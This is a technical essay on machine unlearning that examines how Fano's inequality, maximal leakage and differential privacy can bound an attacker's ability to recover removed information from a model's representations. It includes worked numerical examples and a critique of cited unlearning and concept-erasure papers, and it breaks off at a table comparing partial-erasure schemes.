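# Can Information Theory Certify That Removed Information Is Unrecoverable from a Model's Representations?

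## What the two inequalities say and what a guarantee needs

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a trained model lose chosen data or knowledge. The demand came first from privacy law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces it to about 2016, when researchers and policymakers wanted to honour the European Union's "right to be forgotten" without retraining a model from scratch for each deletion request. Developers have since turned to unlearning for copyright and safety too, for example to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a language model.

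Developers cannot delete a fact from a model the way they delete a row from a database, because training spreads the information it extracts from the data across the model's weights, the numbers it adjusts. Nobody can identify which weights store a particular phone number. Most removal methods for generative models therefore change the model, or the system around it, until the unwanted content stops appearing, and developers judge the result by prompting the model and checking its answers.

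A neural network, however, computes a long vector of numbers at each layer between the input and the answer. Each vector is a representation of the input, and it may still contain information that the answers no longer show. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests this on 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a representation into separate features, to find the features specific to the forgotten class in the intermediate layers. Steering the running model with those features recovered a large share of the supposedly lost information for most of the methods. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, distinguishes methods that aim to remove information from those that aim only to suppress it, and describes full and irreversible erasure as hard to guarantee.

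An attacker here is anyone who can read the representation and wants the hidden content, such as a person running a downloaded open model at home or an intruder on a company's server. When an attack fails, the developer learns only that this attack failed. A certificate is stronger because it proves an upper limit on an attacker's success under stated assumptions. Two inequalities from information theory seem well suited to providing one, because together they turn a limit on the remaining information into a limit on every attacker's success.

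### Entropy and the data-processing inequality

Let S be the hidden variable, with M possible values, and let R be the representation that the model computes from an input X. The entropy of S measures the uncertainty about S before anyone has looked at R:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s),

where the sum runs over the M values and p(s) is the probability of each. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, natural logarithms in nats. If all M values are equally likely, H(S) = log M, so a secret with 1024 equally likely values has an entropy of 10 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin the value down.

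The conditional entropy H(S|R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing R. To compute it, take the entropy of S for each possible value of R and average, weighting each value of R by its probability. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R).

It is zero exactly when S and R are independent, and it equals H(S) when R determines S.

The attacker sees R and produces a guess Ŝ. If R is the attacker's only source of knowledge about S, the variables form a chain, S → R → Ŝ, in which Ŝ is independent of S given R. The data-processing inequality then gives I(S;Ŝ) ≤ I(S;R). *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) proves this in two steps. Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so H(S|Ŝ) ≥ H(S|Ŝ,R). Ŝ adds no information about S beyond what R provides, so H(S|Ŝ,R) =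 H(S|R). Together these give H(S|Ŝ) ≥ H(S|R), and subtracting each side from H(S) gives the inequality. If the attacker also has side information K about S from elsewhere, the chain no longer holds and the inequality in this form doesn't apply.

By the same inequality, an answer computed from R alone can carry no more information about S than R does, but it can carry much less, so clean outputs are weak evidence that S is gone from R. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) bases its analysis of language models on this asymmetry. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns them into text. Making the decoder insensitive to S brings the information about S in the output close to zero, but the paper's lower bound on the information in the hidden representations depends only on the backbone and stays above zero however the decoder is changed.

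### Fano's inequality

Robert Fano derived the second inequality in the early 1950s while teaching at MIT. It links the uncertainty that remains about S to P_e, the probability that the guess is wrong. In its sharp form it reads

H(S|R) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log(M − 1),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Scarlett and Cevher give an intuitive reading. Suppose somebody has the guess and wants to settle the true value. They can first ask whether the guess is right, and that question carries an uncertainty of h(P_e). Only in the fraction P_e of cases where the guess is wrong does anything remain to settle, and then at most M − 1 values are left, which adds no more than log(M − 1). The sum limits H(S|Ŝ), and by the data-processing inequality H(S|R) is no larger than that.

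If S is uniform, two simplifications (h is at most log 2, and M − 1 is less than M) lead to the weak form, which is the one most papers quote:

P_e ≥ 1 − (I(S;R) + log 2) / log M.

Both forms hold for every decoder, meaning any procedure that turns R into a guess Ŝ. This is because H(S|R) and I(S;R) depend only on the joint distribution of S and R, not on the attacker. A larger network, more training data or a future algorithm would change Ŝ but not H(S|R). Both forms are therefore much broader than a limit on usable information, which covers only what a stated family of predictors can extract.

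If S is uniform over M = 1024 values and R leaks 2 of the 10 bits, the weak form gives P_e ≥ 1 − (2 + 1)/10 = 0.7, so every attacker is wrong at least 70% of the time. For the sharp form, H(S|R) = 8, and the smallest P_e that satisfies 8 ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log 1023 is about 71.4%. With this many values, the two forms hardly differ.

When M = 2, the sharp form can limit an attacker's accuracy but the weak form cannot. This case matters because many attributes that developers want to remove are binary, such as whether a given record was in the training data. The denominator log M is then 1 bit and the numerator is at least 1 bit, so the weak form's lower bound on P_e is zero or negative, even when R carries no information about S. Scarlett and Cevher single out the binary case as one that calls for the sharp form, which here reduces to H(S|R) ≤ h(P_e). If R leaks 0.1 bit about a fair binary S,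 h(P_e) must be at least 0.9, so P_e is at least about 0.316 and no attacker can exceed roughly 68% accuracy.

That is well above the 50% of a coin toss, even though 0.1 bit sounds small. Because h is flat near 50%, the attacker's possible advantage grows with the square root of the leak. Cutting the leak tenfold to 0.01 bit still allows about 56% accuracy, and limiting accuracy to 52% requires a leak of roughly 0.001 bit. Certifying that a binary attribute has been removed therefore requires a very small upper bound on I(S;R).

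The weak form also assumes that S is uniform and can be false when it is not. Suppose that an answer has 1024 possible values but that nearly all the probability lies evenly on four of them. If nothing leaks, an attacker who names one of the four is wrong about 75% of the time, yet the weak form for uniform S would wrongly put the error at 90% or more. The sharp form remains true because it makes no assumption about the prior, but it guarantees an error of only about 14%. Scarlett and Cevher note this looseness for strongly uneven priors, where H(S) is far below log M, and point to variants that use the prior more carefully. This matters for unlearning because real facts are seldom uniform. For example, a person's nationality or profession is often easy to guess from their name.

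### What an average hides

P_e and I(S;R) are both averages over all records, so neither describes what happens to one person. In the earlier example, the secret has 10 bits and the leak is 2 bits. A representation could leak that much by always containing the first two bits of S and nothing else. It could also contain all of S for one record in five and nothing about the other four. The average leak would still be 0.2 × 10 = 2 bits, but a fifth of the people would have their entire secret exposed.

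Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss a sharper example, which they take from Geoffrey Smith. The secret is 64 bits long. One channel reveals all of it one time in eight and otherwise emits a constant, while a second channel always emits the first nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first channel and 9 bits for the second, so by that measure the first is slightly safer. But an attacker can guess the secret at least one time in eight from the first channel, and only one time in 2^55 from the second. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) traces the problem to the measure's origin. Average bits are a good measure for a communication line that people use many times, but a poor one for an adversary who sees a single output.

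Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage instead. Seeing R raises the chance of correctly guessing a function of the secret by some factor, and this measure is the logarithm of that factor for the function where it is largest. Maximal leakage is never smaller than the mutual information. The table compares three representations of the 10-bit secret, each with 2 bits of mutual information.

| What R contains | Success of the best single guess | Records that R gives away with certainty | Maximal leakage |
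|---|---|---|---|
| The first two bits of S, always | 0.4% | none | 2 bits |
| All of S for one record in five, otherwise nothing | 20.1% | 20% | 7.7 bits |
| A favoured value that is right 28.6% of the time, with all others equally likely | 28.6% | none | 8.2 bits |

Fano's inequality is exact for the representation with a favoured value. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) gives the condition for equality: for every value of R, the best guess has probability 1 − P_e and the remaining M − 1 values share the rest equally. Under any other pattern, the attacker's success falls below the limit. So 28.6% is a true upper limit on the attacker's average success, but not on success against a particular individual. In the middle row, the attacker succeeds every time against a fifth of individuals and knows which ones they are.

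Maximal leakage separates the rows better than mutual information does, but it also averages over the values of R, and Issa and colleagues state that it suits a designer who tolerates rare disclosures. Protecting each record separately requires a measure that takes the worst value of R, such as local differential privacy, which they analyse in the same framework. A bound on I(S;R) limits individual exposure only indirectly. If R leaks 2 bits out of 10, it can fully disclose at most about one record in five, and if it leaks 0.01 bit, at most one in a thousand.

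### Attackers with several guesses

An attacker who can check a guess, by trying a password or dialling a number, will not stop at one. The fitting question is how often the true value is missing from a list of L candidates. Write P_L for that probability. The version of Fano's inequality that Sason and Verdú cite for lists of fixed length can be put as

H(S|R) ≤ h(P_L) + P_L log(M − L) + (1 − P_L) log L.

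The same reasoning applies, except that a successful list still leaves L values to choose from. For uniform S, Scarlett and Cevher's inequality for approximate recovery gives the weak form, P_L ≥ 1 − (I(S;R) + log 2) / log(M/L). The attacker now only has to find the right block among M/L, rather than one value among M.

With M = 1024, a leak of 2 bits and L = 10, the weak form gives a lower bound of 55.1% on the failure rate, and the sharp form gives about 55.3%. Allowing ten guesses instead of one therefore raises the upper bound on the attacker's success rate from 28.6% to 44.7%. If the attacker can vary the length of the list from case to case, up to L entries, *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) proves a slightly looser inequality, with log M in place of log(M − L). A certificate that covers only the single best guess understates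 the risk when the attacker can check guesses.

### Two meanings of S

Entropy and mutual information need a random variable, and in unlearning S can be random in two quite different ways.

S can be an attribute of the input. For example, if a model reads job applications and S is the applicant's sex, both S and R change from one application to the next. The probabilities are frequencies in a population of inputs, so I(S;R) has a definite value for a single model with fixed weights. S has this meaning in concept erasure, which transforms representations so that an attribute of the input can no longer be read from them.

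S can also be a fact stored in the weights, such as one particular person's phone number. For one model and one question, the number does not vary, so H(S) and I(S;R) are both zero, and the formulas would certify perfect removal even for a model that recites the number on request. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, had the same problem measuring memorisation, because there is only one dataset and one trained model, and nobody can compute an entropy from one sample. They switched to a definition based on compression, under which a model has memorised a text if the text can be described more briefly with the model than without it.

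Fano's inequality needs a different remedy, which is to randomize what the model learns. An evaluator draws the phone number at random from M candidates, trains the model on it, applies the unlearning method and then reads R. S is now random, R depends on it through the weights, and I(S;R) describes the whole procedure across all possible runs. Morris and colleagues did something similar in one set of experiments, training models on uniformly random bitstrings because the information content of such strings is known exactly.

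The two meanings are easy to confuse when S is the answer to a question. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses questions about fictitious authors as one of its examples. If the question varies, S varies with it, and each question has one correct answer. Any representation that identifies the question therefore determines S, so H(S|R) = 0 and I(S;R) is at its maximum. This is true even of a model that never saw the answers. An attacker could use that model's representation to look up the answer in an answer key, but would learn nothing about the answer without the key. A high I(S;R) over a set of questions therefore doesn't prove that the weights hold the answers. Showing that requires keeping the question fixed and varying the fact.

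### Two goals of unlearning

Guarantees for unlearning also differ in their goals. One goal is to make the unlearned model indistinguishable from a retrained reference, which is a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten (the forget set). Bogen and colleagues report that researchers often call such retraining the "gold standard". *The Unseen Threat* (2026) gives a common formal version, (ε, δ)-unlearning. For every set of possible models, the probability that the unlearned model falls in the set must be at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. The paper adds that this framework assumes that training has a unique solution or settles on a unique distribution over solutions, which may limit its use for complex models. *Mirror Mirror on the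 Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) recasts the goal as a cryptographic security game in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model.

The other goal is that S should be irrecoverable from both the hidden representations and the outputs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* requires this of true unlearning, and Fano's inequality addresses this goal.

A model can meet one goal and miss the other. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. When a user supplies that person's age and address, the model correctly infers their health status from the pattern in the other people's records. The unlearning is perfect by the standard of the retrained reference, but the model still reveals the person's health status. The guarantee in (ε, δ)-unlearning is likewise relative to the reference. It implies that an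 attack succeeds against the unlearned model with probability at most e^ε times its probability of success against the reference, plus δ. If the attack works 30% of the time on the reference, then ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 still allow it to work about 34% of the time on the unlearned model.

Conversely, a model could compute the same blank vector for every question about the forget set. Nobody could recover the answers from that vector by any method. But anyone could distinguish the model from a retrained one, which would process those questions like any others, and the blank vector would reveal which questions the developers had targeted. This may well be acceptable when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge. But if a person doesn't want anyone to know that the model was ever trained on their data, the vector leaks a different S, namely membership in the forget set.

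### Three questions for any certificate

The inequalities limit how well an attacker can recover S only if we have an upper limit on I(S;R). The size of R always provides one, but it is nearly always too large to be useful. Scarlett and Cevher use it in a toy example, where n binary observations can carry at most n bits. A representation of 4096 numbers with 16 bits each can carry 65,536 bits, so its size does not rule out recovering a 10-bit secret. Attacks cannot provide an upper limit either. If an attacker names the right value among 1024 in 28.6% of cases, Fano's inequality shows that R carries at least 2 bits about S, but if an attacker fails, the attack may just have been a poor one. A useful limit has to come from a proof about how the model produces R, or from an estimate that itself needs justification.

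A bound on I(S;R) covers any attacker who knows nothing about S except through R, even one with unlimited computing power. The list version also covers attackers who guess repeatedly. Some certificates are narrower, covering only a class of decoders or only attackers without outside knowledge of the subject.

Finally, I(S;R) is an average over some distribution of inputs or training runs, so the limit may not hold for prompts that are rare in that distribution, and an attacker can choose those prompts. An attacker may also read more than one representation. Scarlett and Cevher show that the total information is at most the sum of the separate limits if the readings are independent of each other given S. Without that condition, the total may exceed the sum. For example, let S be a single bit and W the toss of a fair coin. Suppose one layer holds W, and another holds 0 when S and W agree and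 1 when they differ. Neither layer alone carries any information about S, but the two together determine it.

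## Training with noise: a Fano bound that covers every attacker

One way to prove an upper limit on I(S;R) is to add random noise of a chosen strength during training. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2023) uses Fano's inequality to show that such noise limits every attacker's success. Here R is the whole trained model rather than a single activation vector. Anyone who has the model can compute its activations on any input, so by the data-processing inequality the limit also covers those activations.

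### The reconstruction game

Guo and colleagues describe a game between a developer and an attacker. The training data consist of one private record and any number of other records. The attacker knows the other records, the training algorithm, the finished model, and everything in the private record except one attribute, S, but doesn't know the random numbers used in training. S takes one of M values with known probabilities. The developer draws S, trains the model and gives it to the attacker, who wins by naming the exact value of S. A guess of 50 for someone aged 49 counts as a loss, so the paper suggests using age ranges as the values of S when a close guess would also be harmful.

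An attacker may win often just because S is easy to guess. Let p* be the probability of the most likely value, which is also the success rate of the best blind guess. The advantage is

Adv = (1 − P_e − p*) / (1 − p*).

A blind guess has an advantage of 0 and an attacker who is always right has an advantage of 1. If the most common value has a probability of 60% and the attacker is right 70% of the time, the advantage is 0.25.

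### From noise to a cap on the leak

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. A training algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and for every set O of possible models,

P(model from the first dataset is in O) ≤ e^ε · P(model from the second dataset is in O).

Rényi differential privacy is a family of weaker conditions, indexed by a number α. Let P and Q be the distributions of the models trained on the two datasets. The Rényi divergence of order α is

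D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q. An algorithm satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi differential privacy if this divergence is at most ε for every such pair of datasets. As α goes to infinity, the condition becomes ε-differential privacy, which takes the worst case over all models. At α = 1 the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over models drawn from P.

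The usual way to train a neural network with noise is differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient for each record, which is a vector that determines how the record changes the weights. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds Gaussian noise. The shortening limits how far one record can move the result, whatever the record contains. If that distance is at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, one step satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order α with ε = αΔ²/(2σ²), and the values of ε add up over the steps.

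Guo and colleagues then show that I(S;R) ≤ ε, in nats. Mutual information is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of R for one value of S and the overall distribution of R, which is a mixture of the distributions for all M values. Because the divergence is convex, the divergence from a mixture is at most the average of the divergences from its components. Each component comes from a dataset that differs from the actual one in a single record, so each of those divergences is at most ε. The proof works for any probabilities of S, so the bound does not depend on what the attacker believed beforehand.

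### From the cap to a limit on the attacker

Let μ be the cap on I(S;R) and t the attacker's error probability. Since H(S|R) is at least H(S) − μ, Fano's inequality requires

g(t) = H(S) − μ − h(t) − t log(M − 1) ≤ 0.

The algorithm looks for the smallest t that satisfies this. If μ is at least H(S), it returns an advantage of 1, which means the bound excludes nothing. Otherwise g is positive at t = 0, falls steadily, and is zero or negative at t = 1 − 1/M, so a binary search can find the crossing point. With M = 1000 equally likely values and a cap of 1 nat, the first midpoint is about 0.5. g is still positive there, so the search continues above it and converges to about 0.779. The attacker is therefore wrong at least 77.9% of the time, which limits the advantage to 0.22.

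Guo and colleagues plot this limit against ε for several values of M and find that the curves flatten as M grows. Running their algorithm for uniform S gives these upper limits on the advantage:

| M | ε = 1 nat | ε = 5 nats | ε = 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | 0.65 | no limit | no limit |
| 1000 | 0.22 | 0.80 | no limit |
| 10^6 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 10^10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

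The paper concludes that ε can grow in proportion to log M at a given level of risk. This is because, for uniform S, the weak form limits the success rate to at most (ε + log 2)/log M, which depends mainly on the ratio of ε to log M when M is large. But the paper's illustration is misleading. It equates the advantage at ε ≈ 23 for a ten-digit number with the advantage at ε = 1 for membership inference, where the attacker only has to tell whether a record was in the training data (M = 2). In both cases ε is at least as large as the entropy of the secret, so the algorithm returns 1 and the bound gives no protection.

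A smaller leak does give a usable limit. A uniformly random ten-digit number has an entropy of log₂ 10^10 ≈ 33.2 bits. If the noise caps the leak at 10 bits, or about 6.9 nats, the weak form gives P_e ≥ 1 − (10 + 1)/33.2 ≈ 0.67, so every attacker is wrong at least about 67% of the time.

### Comparison with real attacks

Guo and colleagues first tested the bound on synthetic secrets with M = 10. One test used randomized response, which outputs the true value with probability 1 − q and otherwise a value drawn uniformly from all ten. They simulated the best possible attacker 100,000 times for each setting. When they put the exact mutual information into Fano's inequality, the bound matched the attacker's advantage. The general cap on mutual information from Rényi differential privacy gave a looser bound. At q = 0.5, for example, the best attacker is right 55% of the time, an advantage of 0.5.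 The exact mutual information is 0.63 nats, but the general cap at order 1 is 1.2 nats, which limits the advantage only to about 0.73.

A second test used medical records from a clinical trial of the blood thinner warfarin. The model was a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose, and S was the patient's variant of the VKORC1 gene, with probabilities of 36.7%, 33.9% and 29.4% for its three values. The developer added Gaussian noise to the finished weights. For this case the paper proves a tighter cap,

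I(S;R) ≤ −Σ p(s) log(p(s) + (1 − p(s)) e^(−Δ²/(2σ²))),

where Δ is the largest distance between the models that the three gene variants would produce. Unlike ε, this cap never exceeds H(S). At σ = 0.1 it limited the advantage to about 0.1, so the attacker could be right about 43% of the time instead of 36.7%. The prediction error rose only moderately, and three different attacks all stayed below the limit. The ordinary privacy parameter at this noise level was about 2, which on its own would have suggested weaker protection.

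The third test comes closest to the secrets that language models memorise. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, on one sentence giving a fictitious credit card number, where the "number" was a single token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,256. The attacker guessed the token whose log-probability rose most during fine-tuning. Over 1000 runs per setting, the attack's advantage stayed well below the proven limit, which was close to 0.5 at ε = 6 nats. The ordinary form of Fano's inequality gives a looser limit there, about 0.62, but Guo and colleagues also use a version for every Rényi order, and orders above 1 lower the limit. They attribute most of the remaining gap between the attack and the limit to the general cap on mutual information. If they are right, the certificate overstates the danger here, though a better attack could also close part of the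 gap.

### What the certificate covers

The developer chose the maximum gradient length and the noise strength, and these determine the cap on I(S;R). Nobody therefore has to estimate the leak from samples, and no future attack can overturn the bound. Someone still has to check that the code does what the proof assumes.

The cap still holds when the attacker has side information, provided that information comes from outside the training run. Such information changes only the prior, but this can make the cap useless. If the attacker has already narrowed a ten-digit number down to two candidates, the entropy of S falls from 33.2 bits to at most 1 bit, and a cap of 10 bits no longer rules anything out. A second model trained on the same record is another source of information, and the two models' caps add up.

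The guarantee also weakens if the same fact occurs in several records. Suppose that r records contain the same phone number. Under ε-differential privacy, changing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so changing all r of them raises the cap to rε. With Gaussian noise the cap can rise faster, because the r records together can move the result r times as far, and the formula squares this distance. If the cap is 1 bit for one record, then for ten records it is 10 bits under ε-differential privacy and as much as 100 bits with Gaussian noise, which is more than the 33.2 bits that a ten-digit number contains. A guarantee calibrated to single records therefore cannot cover famous facts, which occur in thousands of documents.

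Adding noise reduces accuracy, and Guo and colleagues call the loss huge when ε has to be small. Results from a linear model with a few dozen weights are little evidence of how much accuracy a large language model would lose. The developer must also add the noise during training or before release, so nobody can obtain this certificate for a model that is already public.

### Maximal leakage and the best single guess

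For the ten-digit number, a leak of 10 bits still lets Fano's inequality allow a success rate of about one in three, when a blind guess succeeds one time in ten billion. A cap on the average leak cannot rule out full disclosure in nearly a third of all training runs, but a cap on maximal leakage can. For a discrete R, Issa and colleagues prove the formula

L(S→R) = log Σ_r max_s P(r|s),

and the chance of a correct guess is at most e^L · p*. If L is 10 bits, the factor is 2^10 = 1024, so the success rate is at most about one in ten million. The same factor applies if the attacker decides what to guess only after seeing R, or has several guesses, as long as the blind attacker in the comparison has as many.

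For a uniform secret this limit is exact. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (Béguinot, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is about attackers who measure an encryption device's power consumption or radiation to find its key. Béguinot and colleagues show that Fano's inequality, generalised to Rényi orders, becomes an equality at order infinity, where the leak equals log M plus the logarithm of the best attacker's success rate. They also prove that the cap on this leak grows in proportion to the number of measurements, much as the cap under ε-differential privacy grows with the number of records that repeat a fact.

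Maximal leakage also gives tighter limits for binary attributes. For a fair binary S, a maximal leakage of 0.1 bit limits accuracy to 2^0.1/2, or about 53.6%, whereas 0.1 bit of mutual information allows up to 68%.

But maximal leakage L is harder to bound. Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of the mutual information bounds it, so a developer who has shown only that I(S;R) is small cannot turn that result into a bound on L. ε-differential privacy does guarantee that L is at most ε, because each term max_s P(r|s) in the sum is at most e^ε times P(r|s′) for some fixed value s′, and the probabilities P(r|s′) sum to 1 over r. Gaussian noise, however, does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε, since αΔ²/(2σ²) grows without limit as α does.

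For Gaussian noise, an intermediate order gives much of the benefit. Guo and colleagues quote an earlier bound by Borja Balle and colleagues, under which the success rate against a uniform secret is at most (e^ε/M)^((α−1)/α). Suppose there is enough noise for the order-1 formula to cap the mutual information of the ten-digit number at 10 bits. The bound is then lowest when α is about 1.8, and the success rate is at most 0.9%. With the same noise, the order-1 cap alone gave a limit of 33%. A developer who trains with Gaussian noise should therefore compute the limit at several orders and report the lowest.

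### From private training to unlearning

Differential privacy protects every record in advance, while Rényi unlearning uses the same divergence for a model changed after a deletion request. Rényi unlearning requires the Rényi divergence of order α between the distributions of the unlearned model and the retrained reference to be at most ε. As *The Unseen Threat* notes, this implies (ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-unlearning for any δ between 0 and 1. With α = 11, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first parameter is about 1.25.

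Fano's inequality applies here too. Suppose S occurs only in the forget set. The retrained reference then has a distribution that does not depend on S. Mutual information is at most the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from any fixed distribution, so I(S;R) ≤ ε, where R is now the unlearned model. This bound covers the whole forget set, even if hundreds of its records repeat the same fact. It fails if a copy of the fact remains in the retained data, because the reference then depends on S. It also does not protect against an attacker who kept a copy of the original model.

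One way to get such a guarantee is to continue training on the retained data with noisy gradients. *The Unseen Threat* points out that ε is then larger when the loss function is less smooth. The developer therefore has to prove how smooth the loss is as well as choose the noise.

### How much a model must store in order to forget

Many practical unlearning methods use only the trained model and the forget set, without the retained data. For example, they may train the model to do worse on the forgotten examples. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) examines when such a method can match retraining and gives an example in which it cannot. A simple learner sees positive and negative examples on a line and returns the position of the leftmost positive one. If two datasets share that example but differ in the position of the next positive one, the learner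 returns the same model for both. An algorithm that sees only this model and the request to delete the shared example must therefore treat the two datasets alike, even though retraining would give two different models.

For a hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap, the two retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart. If the unlearning algorithm adds fixed-strength Gaussian noise, no finite ε holds for all datasets, even when the request concerns a single record.

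Radić and colleagues use Fano's inequality to find out how much a model must store for forget-only unlearning to succeed. They start from an unlearning algorithm that is seldom wrong and conclude that its input must contain a lot of information, which reverses Guo and colleagues' argument from a small leak to an attacker who must often be wrong. Let β be an upper limit on the probability that the unlearned model differs from the retrained one. If there are q possible retrained models, Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty about the right one, once the unlearned model is known, to h(β) + β log(q − 1). The trained model must have supplied the rest of the information needed to identify the retrained model, since the forget set alone does not provide it. They then add up these requirements over many possible deletion requests, counting for each request only what the earlier ones did not already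 reveal.

For the learner on a line, with N possible positions, n training examples and requests to delete up to d examples, the result is

I(training data; trained model) ≥ d · [log(N/n) − β log(N/n − 1) − h(β)],

provided that n is at least 2d. Take n = 1000 examples and N = 1,024,000 positions. The ordinary model is a single position and carries log₂ 1024 = 10 bits about the data. A model that supports exact deletion of up to 100 examples must carry at least 1000 bits. If the unlearning may fail 10% of the time, it still needs about 853 bits. In a case with ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression, the gap is starker still. For the datasets that Radić and colleagues construct, all the fitted coefficients are zero and carry no information, but exact deletion of single records requires about 0.2 bits for every training example.

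Storing this much about the training data in the model weakens privacy, since a user or an intruder may read it. Keeping the retained data on a secure server and using it for each deletion avoids the problem. Training with noise also avoids it, within limits. If the model satisfies differential privacy with a small ε, then for a single deletion the unchanged model is already close in distribution to a retrained one. The lower bound still holds but is weak in this case, because two training runs on the same data often produce different models, which makes β large.

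### Residual knowledge near forgotten samples

*The Unseen Threat* reports a failure that seems to persist even under formal guarantees. The paper measures how often an unlearned model still assigns the original label to many slightly, randomly altered copies of an image it should have forgotten, then divides this by the same figure for one retrained model. It calls a ratio above 1 residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge when the alterations had a size of about 0.03. The amount varied by unlearning method. Further training on only the retained images left about as much residual knowledge as the original model had, and retraining only the last layers left traces in the earlier ones.

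The finding does not contradict the formal guarantee. As the paper states, (ε, δ)-unlearning still holds after any further processing of the model, which includes altering an image and reading the label. The guarantee therefore covers altered images, but its probabilities are taken over all the models that unlearning or retraining could have produced. The experiment compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, and the guarantee does not limit how much such a pair can differ. Even two models retrained on the same data with different random seeds can label an altered image differently. Perfect unlearning, with ε = δ = 0, makes the distributions of unlearned and retrained models identical, but the paper treats it as if it made the two models themselves identical.

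The paper's theoretical results do not refute the guarantee either. The paper derives a probability of 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) for drawing a model at which the two distributions differ by more than a factor of e^(2ε). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about one draw in 4,800, which the δ in the definition already allows. The proof that the models must disagree near some inputs assumes that they disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

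Some of the measured residual knowledge may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs, and comparing two independently retrained models would show how much. Variation alone is unlikely to explain why further training on the retained images keeps the ratio near the original model's. But that method, like most in the experiment, has no formal guarantee. For such methods, residual knowledge is evidence of incomplete removal that tests on the unaltered images can miss.

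To remedy this, the paper fine-tunes the model until it no longer recognises altered copies of the forgotten images. Fine-tuning reduced residual knowledge, but penalising larger alterations makes the loss less smooth, which raises the ε that noisy training can guarantee. The remedy also isn't designed to protect the images' labels. The retrained CIFAR-10 model, which had never seen the forgotten images, still labelled about 90.5% of them correctly because it had learned from other photographs of the same kind of object.

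## Perfect erasure of an attribute and what it costs

Noise in training limits how much anyone can learn from a model about its training records. In concept erasure, S is instead an attribute of the input, such as a job applicant's sex, and the developer alters the representation R without retraining the model. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) derives how much of R can remain if the alteration removes all information about S.

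### The most that can survive

Let f be the erasure function and R′ = f(R) the erased representation, which is all the attacker now sees. The paper assumes that R has finitely many possible values, more than S has, and that f takes only R as input, so that it works on inputs with no recorded attribute. It also assumes that the groups have disjoint supports, meaning that no value of R occurs in two groups, so R determines S before the erasure. The paper's example is erasing gender from word vectors, which are finite in number because the vocabulary is finite.

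Erasure is perfect if I(S;R′) = 0. A constant function achieves this but destroys everything else too, so the paper measures utility as I(R;R′), the information that R′ keeps about R. The limit on utility comes from splitting the information that R′ carries about the pair (R, S) in two ways:

I(R;R′) + I(S;R′|R) = I(S;R′) + I(R;R′|S).

The second term on the left is zero because f uses nothing but R. The last term is at most H(R|S), the entropy of R within a group. Hence

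I(R;R′) ≤ I(S;R′) + H(R|S),

and a perfect erasure keeps at most H(R|S). Because R determines S, this limit equals H(R) − H(S). In principle, then, erasing a binary attribute costs at most 1 bit.

For example, suppose R takes eight equally likely values, written as three bits, and S is the first bit. Then H(R) = 3 bits and H(R|S) = 2 bits. Keeping only the last two bits erases S perfectly and retains 2 of the 3 bits of information in R, the most that any function that perfectly erases S can retain.

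### Partial erasure

A developer who wants to keep more must accept a leak, which the paper calls relaxed erasure. The erasure funnel ε(u) is the smallest leak I(S;R′) of any function that keeps at least u bits about R. Chowdhury and colleagues take its bounds from earlier work by Flavio Calmon and colleagues:

max{0, u − H(R|S)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(S;R) / H(R).

Rearranging the inequality above gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows from a crude method that releases R unchanged with probability u/H(R) and a blank otherwise. In the example, any method that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bit, and the table shows three ways to keep 2.5 bits.

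| What R′ contains | Kept about R | Leak about S | Best accuracy on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last two bits | 2 bits | 0 | 50% |
| The last two bits, and the first bit half the time | 2.5 bits | 0.5 bit | 75% |
| The last two bits, and the first bit with an 11% chance of being flipped | 2.5 bits | 0.5 bit | 89% |
| All three bits five times in six, otherwise a blank | 2.5 bits | 0.83 bit | 92% |

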